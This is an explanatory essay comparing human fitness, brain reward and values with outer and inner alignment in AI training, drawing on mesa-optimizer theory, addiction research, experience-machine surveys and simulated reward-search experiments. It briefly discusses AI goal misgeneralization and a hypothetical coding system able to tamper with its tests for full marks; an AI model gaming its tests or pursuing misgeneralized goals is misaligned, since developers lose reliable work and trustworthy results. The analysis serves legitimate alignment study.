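# Genetic fitness and brain reward: two comparisons between humans and trained AI, and the arguments that confuse them

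## Fitness, brain reward and learned values, and their counterparts in AI training

Inclusive genetic fitness, or fitness for short, measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and through relatives who carry the same genes. Brain reward is a signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour during a person's life, and the circuits that produce it are largely specified by genes. Humans do not try to maximize fitness, and people use contraception, for example. Most people do not try to maximize brain reward either, and many who could have an addictive drug decline it.

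Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their trainers want, cite both facts as evidence about future AI. Developers shape a modern system's behaviour through training instead of writing it out by hand. They choose a training signal, which is a reward or a loss (a penalty score) calculated from the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to improve that signal. It is hard to predict what the trained system will pursue in situations that training never included, and humans are the most familiar example of a capable agent produced by this general kind of process.

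Two processes made human beings, one nested inside the other. Natural selection worked on genes over many generations, and learning works on a brain over one lifetime. Fitness measures success under selection, while brain reward drives learning. A human failure to pursue fitness is therefore evidence about selection, and a failure to pursue reward is evidence about learning.

### From natural selection to values

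Genes whose carriers leave more surviving descendants and relatives become more common. Over time, this process has shaped the human genome to build, among much else, a brain with circuits that issue reward and a learning process that the reward trains. A lifetime of learning then gives a person values, meaning whatever they actually pursue, including in situations unlike those they learned in. Selection acts on the genes and affects these values only through what the genes build.

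*Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (2017) points out that an organism cannot sense how its present actions will affect its survival years later, so it has to rely on things it can sense. An essay in Asterisk adds that a reward for survival or reproduction itself would arrive too late to teach anything, because an animal that needed the lesson would already be dead or without a mate. Evolution instead produced intermediate rewards for things such as food, warmth, play and the company of others. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* (2008) describes rewards as proximate goals that tend to improve survival and mating success.

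The Asterisk essay presents a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two interacting systems. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and issues the reward signals. The "learning subsystem", mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do very little at first and learns throughout life. According to the theory, squirrels and humans have learning subsystems with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive people socially because their steering subsystems reward different things. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain is consistent with this theory. It found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory locates the inherited detail. The essay calls the theory "far from validated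 in its details".

Other researchers reject one of its main premises, that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as likely opponents of this claim. If they are right, genes can also shape values without going through reward, by installing ready-made preferences or concepts. Fitness, reward and values would still be distinct, but it would be harder to say how much of a given human value came from learning on reward.

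### What it would mean to maximize reward

Some things are rewarding or punishing without any learning. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, proposes that genes specify a single set of these primary rewards and punishers, which serves both motivation and emotion. In this account, bodily states raise or lower their strength, so hunger makes the taste and smell of food more rewarding. A bell or a banknote acquires value through learning, by predicting primary rewards.

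Popular accounts often equate reward with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The standard theory gives dopamine a narrower job. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to recordings from macaques in the 1990s. Most of the dopamine neurons that the researchers recorded, 55 to 80 per cent, fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, kept their usual rate when a fully expected reward came, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The pattern closely matches a quantity from machine learning, the reward prediction error:

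δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward received now, *V* is the value of a situation (the total reward the learner expects from then on), and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the first, unexpected drop produces an error of +1. Once the animal has learned that juice follows a light, the light produces the error of +1 and the juice produces 0. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is −1.

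Dopamine, on this account, is a teaching signal that tracks how much better events are than expected. Schultz (2010) reports in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* that a fully predicted reward draws no dopamine response. Someone who has come to expect a good dinner every evening still gets the reward, but no burst of dopamine at the table. Summed prediction errors also differ from total reward. When the discounted errors are added up over a stretch of life, with expectations held fixed, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the total discounted reward minus the amount the learner expected at the outset. Once expectations are accurate, this difference averages zero whether the life is rich or poor in reward.

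This picture is still simplified, and no single chemical measurement gives a person's reward. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons behave differently depending on which brain region they project to, that many do not signal anything like a prediction error, and that dopamine in one region ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) links dopamine to learning about events that carry no reward.

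Pleasure is a poor substitute too, because psychologists and neurobiologists typically define a reward by the approach behaviour it elicits, whether or not pleasure accompanies it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes training by reward maximization as optimizing a system to act so as to maximize the expected sum of discounted future rewards. A comparison with humans has to use the same quantity, total reward over time. A student who skips a party to revise gives up reward tonight, possibly for more of it next year, so her choice is not evidence either way about whether she maximizes reward. Only a choice that lowers her expected total would show that she does not, and that total depends on how steeply she discounts. At a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a reward thirty days away counts for about 4 per cent of the same reward today. Nobody knows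 the right factor for a human brain, if there is a single one, so claims about whether people maximize reward are less certain than they usually sound.

### Three gaps

Fitness, brain reward and learned values can be compared in three pairs. The *fitness gap* is the difference between what humans value and what would maximize their genetic fitness. The *reward gap* is the difference between what a learner values and what would maximize its own reward signal. The *specification gap* is the difference between what a reward signal rewards and what the process that made it selects for, or the person who made it wants. In humans, this is the difference between what triggers brain reward and what spreads genes.

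The fitness gap is the joint result of the other two. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a man's fitness would be highest if he ate 5 grams of salt a day, that his lifetime reward would be highest at 12 grams, and that he has listened to his doctor and aims for 6. His specification gap is +7, his reward gap is −6, and his fitness gap is their sum, +1. His sister, with the same body and the same reward circuits, has made cured ham a point of family pride and aims for 14. Her specification gap is also +7, but her reward gap is +2 and her fitness gap is +9. In general:

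(values − fitness) = (values − reward) + (reward − fitness)

The reward term cancels on the right-hand side, so the equation always holds. The two components nearly cancel for the brother and add up for the sister. Real values concern many things at once. In that case, if a common scale exists at all, the gaps are related like the sides of a triangle, so the fitness gap can be as large as the sum of the other two or as small as the difference between them.

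A small fitness gap can therefore occur even when the reward signal is badly specified and the learner ignores it, and a large fitness gap on its own doesn't show which component is responsible. Many arguments from human evolution to AI start from the size of the fitness gap alone.

The components also have different causes. A specification gap can open when the environment changes but the reward circuits remain fitted to the conditions under which they were selected. A reward gap arises during learning. In an earlier version of his chapter on the alignment problem, Byrnes notes that many different sets of values fit any one history of rewards but diverge in new situations. A child punished for lying might learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught, since the rewards so far fit both lessons. Learning also goes wrong when the learner mistakes the cause of a reward or punishment. In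 Byrnes's example, a punch in the stomach from Tessa may leave him a little skittish whenever he sees her. If he had been wrong about who punched him, he would have become wary of someone harmless.

In humans the boundary between the two components is less sharp than the arithmetic makes it look, because the reward signal itself responds to what a person has learned. The Asterisk essay gives the example of feeling ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired scientist. No inherited circuit contains the concept "scientist", so Byrnes proposes that learned circuits predict what the steering subsystem is about to do and so connect abstract thoughts to inborn reactions. What a person comes to care about can then change what their brain rewards, which means that what would maximize reward can change too.

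### Two ways to match humans with AI training

The first mapping treats evolution as the training algorithm. Its best-known version comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the algorithm that searches for a good model the *base optimizer* and its selection criterion the *base objective*. The model it finds is sometimes itself an optimizer, searching through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on its own criterion. They call such a model a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below") and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. In their biological illustration, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is the base objective and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer. The brain's own objective can lead it to do poorly by evolution's standard, for instance when a person decides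 not to have children. In a footnote, they warn that the comparison will not survive intense scrutiny and offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

The same paper introduced the terms *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*. Outer alignment is agreement between the training signal and the developers' intention. Inner alignment is agreement between the training signal and what the trained system pursues, though the paper strictly reserves the term for mesa-optimizers. Its toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door happens to be red. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the red objects, which would be an inner alignment failure. If the developers wanted the agent to leave through the door but rewarded it for merely touching the door, that would be an outer alignment failure,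 even if the agent reliably pursued doors. Bengio and colleagues discuss outer failures as goal misspecification and inner failures as goal misgeneralization.

Byrnes set out the second mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He matches evolution with the engineers, the human genome with the code for training an agent to play Pac-Man, learning within a lifetime with the training run, and an adult's thought and action with the trained agent. His list leaves out fitness, but the rest of it implies that fitness corresponds to the engineers' intention, since selection shaped the genome for fitness and engineers write the code to achieve what they intend. Byrnes prefers this mapping mainly because people design learning algorithms by hand rather than leaving the job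 to a blind search.

| Human case | First mapping: evolution as the training algorithm | Second mapping: evolution as the developers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The developers, writing and revising code |
| Fitness | The coded objective, i.e. the training signal | The developers' intention |
| Genome | The model's parameters | The training code |
| Brain reward | Part of the trained model's inner workings | The training signal |
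| Learning over a lifetime | What the trained model does when it runs | The training run |
| A person's values | The trained model's learned values | The trained model's learned values |
| Fitness gap | Inner misalignment | Outer and inner misalignment combined |
| Reward gap | No counterpart in training | Inner misalignment |
| Specification gap | No counterpart in training | Outer misalignment |
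| No counterpart | The developers' intention | – |

In the first mapping, the whole brain, including its reward circuits, corresponds to the trained model, so the mapping does not distinguish the specification gap from the reward gap. The developers' intention has no human counterpart in this mapping, because nobody chose natural selection for a purpose, as developers choose a loss function. The second mapping includes all three gaps. It is also imperfect, because people keep learning from brain reward until death, whereas developers commonly stop training a system before they put it to use.

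The alignment terms mean almost the same thing for AI under both mappings. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes defines outer alignment as agreement between the designer's intentions and the reward function, and inner alignment as agreement between the reward function and the learned estimate of how good a plan is. A system that has both tries to do what its designer intended. The human example of an inner alignment failure is the fitness gap under the first mapping and the reward gap under the second. Byrnes warns readers about this double usage, and in his earlier version he adds that almost anyone else who uses the terms probably has the evolutionary model in mind.

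This usage is still common. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces inner alignment with the example of humans, whom evolution "optimized" for leaving offspring but who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. It also cites the taste for sweet food, which once led people to scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight. The sweet food example is sound under the first mapping. Under the second, an inborn reward for sweetness that no longer serves the body belongs to the specification gap, so the same taste illustrates *outer* misalignment.

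Both mappings use "what evolution wanted" as shorthand for the kinds of trait that spread. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution "is not a person, and it does not have goals", and restates the argument with evolution as a loss function. This suits the first mapping, since a loss function has no wishes either. The shorthand is a bigger problem for the second mapping, which compares fitness with developers' intentions, because those do exist in people's heads. Developers can see that a half-trained system is going wrong and change the reward, whereas selection can only let some genes spread more than others.

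### What "outer objective" refers to

Writers who compare humans with AI often speak of an AI's "outer objective", which can mean either the coded objective (the quantity that training optimizes) or what the developers want. One commenter on *Doom doubts* uses it for the training target, describing inner alignment as the degree to which a trained model optimizes for the outer objective. Another commenter there describes the model as aligned with an "overall objective", then calls that an objective humans want. In the comments on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a reader who prefers the comparison with a human lifetime applies "outer" to the reward circuitry.

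A reader's summary under *Inner Alignment: Explain Like I'm 12 Edition* confuses a reward function with an intention. It correctly defines outer alignment as finding a reward function that matches our values, and inner alignment as making the AI optimize that reward function. But its example of an inner failure is that people use contraception "instead of doing what evolution intended". Hubinger and colleagues make a similar switch in the paper that coined the terms. They explain the "reward-result gap", a term they take from earlier work, as the difference between the base objective and the objective that a system's behaviour reveals, and then restate it as the difference between what the system does and what its programmers want.

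The ambiguity of "outer objective" makes some arguments misleading. The simplest is that humans do not pursue fitness, that fitness is to humans what the outer objective is to an AI, and that a trained AI will therefore not pursue its outer objective. If the phrase means the coded objective, the conclusion is that the AI will not pursue its training signal. It may still do what its developers want, since the signal may be faulty and the two errors may cancel, as they nearly did for the man with the salt. For example, a coding system might be able to earn full marks by tampering with its tests, but leave them alone because training has given it a preference for working programs. This system has a reward gap, but it does what its developers want.

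If "outer objective" means what the developers intended, the conclusion is that the AI will fail to do what they want. This is the alarming claim, but it leaves open whether the training signal or the learning is at fault, and so which to fix.

To get from the first conclusion to the second, an argument needs a further premise. It could be that the training signal closely captures what the developers intend, or that a system that departs from its signal is unlikely to do so in a way they would like. The latter is somewhat plausible, because only a small share of the possible departures would be helpful, but it needs its own argument, and human indifference to genetic fitness does not provide one. Arguments from brain reward are missing a similar step in the opposite direction. Even if people do not chase their own reward signal and a trained AI will not chase its signal either, the AI's developers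 would still need to know what it pursues instead.

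## Contraception, sweeteners and drugs: which gap each human example shows

Writers who compare humans with AI often use the same few examples: using contraception, drinking diet soda, taking drugs and refusing them. Each of these choices can conflict with genetic fitness, brain reward or both.

### Contraception and low fertility

A couple who use contraception get the reward of sex without the pregnancy. Their reward circuits respond to arousal, orgasm and closeness, whether or not conception follows. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough for selection to favour circuits that reward it, but reliable contraception has broken that link. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, calls the connection between human welfare and evolutionary adaptiveness "purely historic". His example of a direct conflict between them is birth control,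 which raises welfare and reduces the number of offspring. The couple follow reward at the expense of fitness, so this is a specification gap.

Birth rates show that the departure from fitness is widespread. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and Università Cattolica (2025) gives 5 for the 1960s in its summary of a related UN report. In 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 per cent of the world's people, were below 2.1 births per woman, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, which also draws on UN data. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run without migration.

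Global fertility may now be below replacement. The UN's fertility estimate for 2026 is 2.23 births per woman, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that it misses recent declines in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that they calculate a rate of at most 2.19 and put the true global replacement level at about 2.20. They concede that a difference this small is within measurement error.

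Replacement-level fertility is a poor measure of fitness. A person trying to maximize fitness would usually aim far above it wherever extra children survive, so the parents of five in the 1960s were probably falling short too. In principle, small families could increase fitness if parents who invest more in each child end up with more grandchildren. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They followed about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants up to 2009. The descendants of small families were better off, but there were fewer of them, so having few children did lower fitness, at least in that population.

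Contraception also doesn't explain why people want few children, since a couple who want eight can choose not to use it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found the decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, and none of the usual explanations fits that pattern. They conjecture, in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that modernity "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap". If a third child would take enough of its parents' sleep, money and free time, stopping at two may well bring them more reward over a lifetime. Other parents may stop at two for a career that brings them less reward than a third child would have, and they would have a reward gap as well. Nobody has measured lifetime reward in either group. The specification gap is therefore clear for contraception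 and only probable for low fertility as a whole.

If brain reward corresponds to an AI's training signal, the contraception example supports the worry that developers may choose the signal badly, so that a system gets its reward without producing the result they wanted.

### Sweeteners

The saccharin or sucralose in a diet drink activates the sweet receptors on the tongue but supplies almost no energy. This is also a specification gap, but it is narrower than it looks because the brain does not rely on the tongue alone.

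Tan and colleagues (2020), in *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both at first, but within about two days they drank almost only the sugar water. The researchers traced the switch to sensors in the gut that signal to the brain through the vagus nerve. This second check, after taste, makes the reward harder to obtain without the calories. If humans respond similarly, a person with a diet drink gets some of the reward of sugar but not all of it.

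It is also unclear whether the drinker loses any fitness. In *A Trial of Sugar-free or Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Body Weight in Children*, de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 mostly normal-weight children one small drink a day for eighteen months. Half got a drink with 104 kilocalories of sugar, and the rest got a sugar-free version. The sugar group gained 7.37 kilograms on average, and the sugar-free group gained 6.35. Missing that energy would have been a loss for a hungry forager's child, but it was probably harmless or even beneficial for a well-fed one. Sweeteners therefore show that people can get the reward without the calories it used to track, but not that this lowers anyone's fitness. Ice cream, which writers on AI risk have argued about at length, differs from sweeteners because it does provide the calories.

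### Electrodes and drugs

The most direct way to obtain reward is to stimulate the brain's reward circuits. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain*, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put the rats in a box where pressing a lever delivered a brief current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain, spent most of their time pressing the lever. When the experimenters cut the current, the rats soon stopped pressing.

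Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for stimulation and ate too little to survive. These rats were plainly wireheading, and it ruined their fitness. It also reduced their total reward, since a rat that ate enough to stay alive could have kept pressing the lever for months, so only reward in the very near future explains their behavior.

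The human evidence comes from a handful of patients. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients in a now notorious programme. In 1972 he and Charles Moan reported that one man pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself throughout the day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she asked her family to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back. These patients were too few and too ill to show much about how healthy people would behave. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has also questioned whether such stimulation produces much pleasure, as opposed to a strong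 urge for more of it.

The woman's changes of mind fit Ainslie's account of addiction. He argues that an addictive drug gains its hold through the same reward process as any sensible goal, and that only the time course tells the two apart. An addict's preference for the drug is temporary: it is strong when the drug is near and gives way to a different preference at a distance. One mechanism he cites is hyperbolic discounting, which a common formula expresses as

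*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the size of a reward, *D* is the delay before it arrives, and *k* sets how fast its present value *V* falls. Suppose that a dose is worth 10 when taken, that staying sober brings a benefit worth 30 ten days later, and that *k* is 1 per day. With the dose in reach, the user compares 10 with 30/11, or about 2.7, and takes it. Twenty days earlier the same user compares 10/21, about 0.48, with 30/31, about 0.97, and resolves to stay sober. Someone who discounts by a constant factor per day never switches like this. At a factor of 0.9 that person refuses the dose at both times, and at 0.8 takes it at both.

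On this account, drug use follows reward, at least in the short run, and works against fitness. In *Predictive regulation and human design*, Sterling argues that the brain's reward circuits suit a life of frequent small satisfactions but now operate amid resources far beyond biological need. Selection can narrow the gap between reward and fitness, but this takes generations. Ainslie, for example, mentions a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations.

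Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, and cocaine*, used a national survey that had interviewed about 43,000 American adults. From the ages that users gave for their first use and for the start of any dependence, they estimated the chance that a user would ever become dependent:

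| Drug | Users who become dependent | Time by which half of these cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | about 27 years |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | about 13 years |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | about 4 years |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | about 5 years |

Newer estimates for cannabis are somewhat higher. Leung and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier studies in *What is the prevalence and risk of cannabis use disorders among people who use cannabis?* and found that 13 per cent of users were dependent and 22 per cent had some cannabis use disorder.

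The four out of five cocaine users who don't become dependent haven't necessarily felt the reward and chosen something else. Dependence is a clinical diagnosis, and a person can use cocaine every month for years without meeting its criteria. People who try cocaine also differ from people who never do, so the rate of dependence might be higher or lower if the whole population tried it. Nicotine users are by far the most likely to become dependent, although few people would call a cigarette more intense than cocaine, so dependence isn't simply a result of the size of the reward from a single dose.

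### When a refusal shows a reward gap

A person who declines a drug has a reward gap only if they know of the drug and have a fair idea of how rewarding it is, can actually take it, and would get more discounted reward over the rest of their life by taking it than by refusing. Otherwise, refusing is compatible with maximizing reward.

An ordinary refusal of heroin usually meets the knowledge requirement and often the access requirement, but it is harder to tell whether heroin would bring more reward in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heroin gives 50 units of reward a day for thirty days and then takes away 10 units a day for a thousand days, through withdrawal, poverty and illness, while an ordinary life gives 5 units a day throughout. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, heroin comes to about 560 and ordinary life to 500, so a person who refuses is giving up reward. At 0.999,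 heroin comes to about −4,660 and ordinary life to about 3,220, so a reward maximizer would refuse too. A small change in the discount factor can therefore determine whether refusing heroin is evidence against reward maximization.

Even the immediate reward can be smaller than the drug's reputation suggests. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and a lever that gave access to water sweetened with saccharin, and 94 per cent of the rats preferred the saccharin. A rat that chooses saccharin over cocaine may simply be taking the larger reward, and so may a person who turns down cocaine for a good dinner.

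Some refusals come closer to a clean case. Ten republican prisoners starved themselves to death in Northern Ireland in 1981, over periods of 46 to 73 days. They knew what eating was like and could have started again at any meal. Impulse cannot explain a choice they renewed every day for weeks. Reward could still explain it if each man expected life after giving in to be worse than being dead. That is possible, since he would have had to live with having abandoned his comrades, but the explanation is strained. Few of the men can have gained any genetic fitness by dying either, so cases like this probably show both gaps.

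A refusal that passes this test shows that a person values something other than reward, but not how they came to value it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, explains the origin of such values by the role reward plays in learning.

### The experience machine

In the thought experiment *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) stipulated that a larger reward was available. He imagined a device that could give a person any experience they wanted while their body floated in a tank. Anyone inside would believe that it was all real. Nozick expected most people to decline because they want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them, and because they want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". He was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it. A refusal would show that people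 value something above their own pleasure. It would not quite show a reward gap, because pleasure is an imperfect stand-in for brain reward.

When researchers put the question to people, the answers depended heavily on the wording.

| Scenario | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original question | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine; real life is a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
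| Already in the machine; real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Already in the machine; real life is that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| A stranger who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality | about 80 | 55% |
| The same stranger, with equal pleasure in both lives | 81 | 10% |
| A permanent place offered to the respondent | 140 | 42% |
| The same offer, with family and friends all in machines of their own | 101 | 68% |

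Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked first-year students in New Zealand Nozick's original question, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, telling students that they had been living in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that only 13 per cent would return to a prison, and only half would leave for wealth in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are already living, an instance of status quo bias. He restates this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and also points to risk aversion.

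De Brigard's groups had just 24 students each, and his reversed question is also flawed because leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the person had known there. Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. His students advised a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. A slight majority chose the machine, a 40-point rise over Nozick's version. In the slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of those points to cleaning up distracting details, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to removing the status quo.

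The same slides report a newer survey of American adults recruited online, in which 42 per cent said they should accept the machine if it were offered to them. The share rose to 68 per cent when everyone close to them had already gone into machines. Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the two lives open to Weijers's Boris are not equally enjoyable, so a respondent who values reality, but values pleasure more, would still send him to the machine. When Rowland made the lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 respondents chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls it a serious error that respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland had asked respondents to explain their choices,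 and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. The result is good evidence that people care about reality but poor evidence of a reward gap, because Boris gave up no pleasure by living in reality.

Status quo bias weakens the argument because it makes a refusal to enter the machine poor evidence of what someone values. If the same person would stay out of the machine when outside it and stay in when inside it, neither choice reveals a settled preference for reality over reward, and a habit of leaving things alone is hardly a value that training has put in reward's place. The bias doesn't show that people are reward maximizers, though, since someone who turns down a more pleasant life out of inertia still fails to maximize pleasure.

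Other refusals may come from pursuing reward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, by Weijers's count, 34 per cent of those who refused had ignored some of the stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Someone who doubts that the machine works does not expect more pleasure from it. The encyclopedia also gives the argument that the thought of plugging in is distressing now, and people avoid present distress even for a later gain, as when they put off going to the dentist. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and a person who takes that literally would expect the pleasures in the tank to belong to somebody else.

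People can get heroin, but it may not increase their total reward over a lifetime, which weakens it as evidence. The machine would increase total reward by definition, but nobody has ever had to choose whether to use one. Refusing either usually serves fitness, since a life on heroin or in a tank leaves little room for raising children. A person can therefore serve fitness better by declining reward, as the man who followed his doctor's advice about salt did.

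People's refusal of drugs supports the modest claim that a trained AI system need not pursue its own training signal, even when it understands that it could. Contraception cannot support that claim, because a couple who use it give up no reward.

### Four choices scored

The table below scores four choices using invented numbers. Each score compares the option taken with the option turned down, so a fitness score of −8 means the choice is much worse for spreading genes than the alternative. The preference column shows how strongly the person favours the option taken. The three gaps are calculated as in the salt example, with preference representing values.

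| Choice | Fitness | Reward | Preference | Specification gap | Reward gap | Fitness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception, rather than without | −8 | +5 | +5 | +13 | 0 | +13 |
| A diet drink, rather than water | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| A dose of heroin, rather than none | −6 | +4 | +4 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Refusing heroin, rather than taking it | +6 | −4 | +5 | −10 | +9 | −1 |

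In the first three rows, preference matches reward, so the whole fitness gap comes from the specification gap. The person who refuses heroin has a large gap between fitness and reward and another between reward and preference, but the two nearly cancel, so their preference ends up close to what would maximize fitness.

The heroin scores are for a person who discounts the future steeply. If later suffering counts in full, a dose might score −5 for reward instead of +4, and refusing it might score +5 instead of −4. The user's reward gap then rises from 0 to +9, while the refuser's falls from +9 to 0.

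## Two experiments with simulated agents that separate the gaps

Researchers can measure a simulated agent's fitness and lifetime reward exactly, unlike a person's, because they write the rules for both. The two experiments below use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a reward signal. One experiment produced a specification gap that helped the agents, and the other produced a reward gap even though the reward was correct.

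### A search for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) wanted to explain the origin of animal rewards, which reinforcement learning normally takes as given. They simulated agents that each live a single lifetime in some environment and learn to collect reward. A search that stands in for evolution tries many reward functions, which are rules that assign a number to each situation an agent can be in, and picks the one whose agents end up with the most fitness.

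Fitness here is a function *F* that gives one score to a whole history *h*, meaning everything the agent observes and does from its first step to its last. The agent never receives *F* and learns only from its reward function *r*. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper on the same framework, define the optimal reward function as follows (in slightly simplified notation):

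*r*ₒₚₜ = argmaxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)],  where *e* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩

*P* is the range of environments the agent might be born into, with their probabilities, and *e* is one environment drawn from it. ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩ stands for agent *A* learning from reward function *r* in that environment. A candidate reward function's score is the average of *F* over the histories of many agent lifetimes, each spent in an environment drawn from *P*. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest score. Since *A* appears in the formula, the best reward function for one kind of learner may be a poor one for another.

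One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives exactly when its fitness goes up. If fitness were the number of children, this reward would be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Because the search includes this candidate, the winner can't do worse than it. Only an experiment can show whether any other reward does better.

### The hungry-thirsty world

In the 2009 paper, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with some barriers it must walk around. Throughout each lifetime, one corner has food and another has water, but the corners differ between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent must keep returning to the water to continue eating.

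Singh and colleagues considered reward functions made of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and tested 3,240 of them. This one won:

| Agent's state | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | +1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | +0.5 |

Fitness is the same in the top two rows, but the reward differs by 0.04, so a hungry agent improves its reward as soon as it drinks, before it has eaten anything. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for being thirsty while hungry, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they rewarded this so much that the agent didn't eat often enough. The bottom two rows look odd because eating brings more reward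 when the agent is thirsty. The penalty calculation leaves them out because the agent is almost always hungry.

The penalty probably helps because the agent uses Q-learning, which passes information about a distant reward back only one step at a time. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. After every step, it moves the estimate for its last action towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. If the food is ten steps from the water and only eating brings reward, the agent has to make the trip at least ten times before any of the food's value reaches the estimate for drinking. A thirst penalty gives the agent a reason to drink from the beginning.

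The simplest fitness-based reward, a positive number for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. The researchers suggest that this was because the agent explored too little. The agent's estimates of how good each action is start near zero, so when hunger brings a small negative reward, each action it tries looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, and it keeps trying new ones. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect.

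The agents with the winning reward learned to walk back and forth between water and food. They had to discover the locations because these changed from one lifetime to the next. Water was useful in every environment, so the search could build the value of water into the reward.

The reward for avoiding thirst is a specification gap, but it raised fitness, unlike the gap in the contraception example. Removing the thirst reward and rewarding only what counted as fitness would have left the agents worse off.

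### When fitness makes a bad reward

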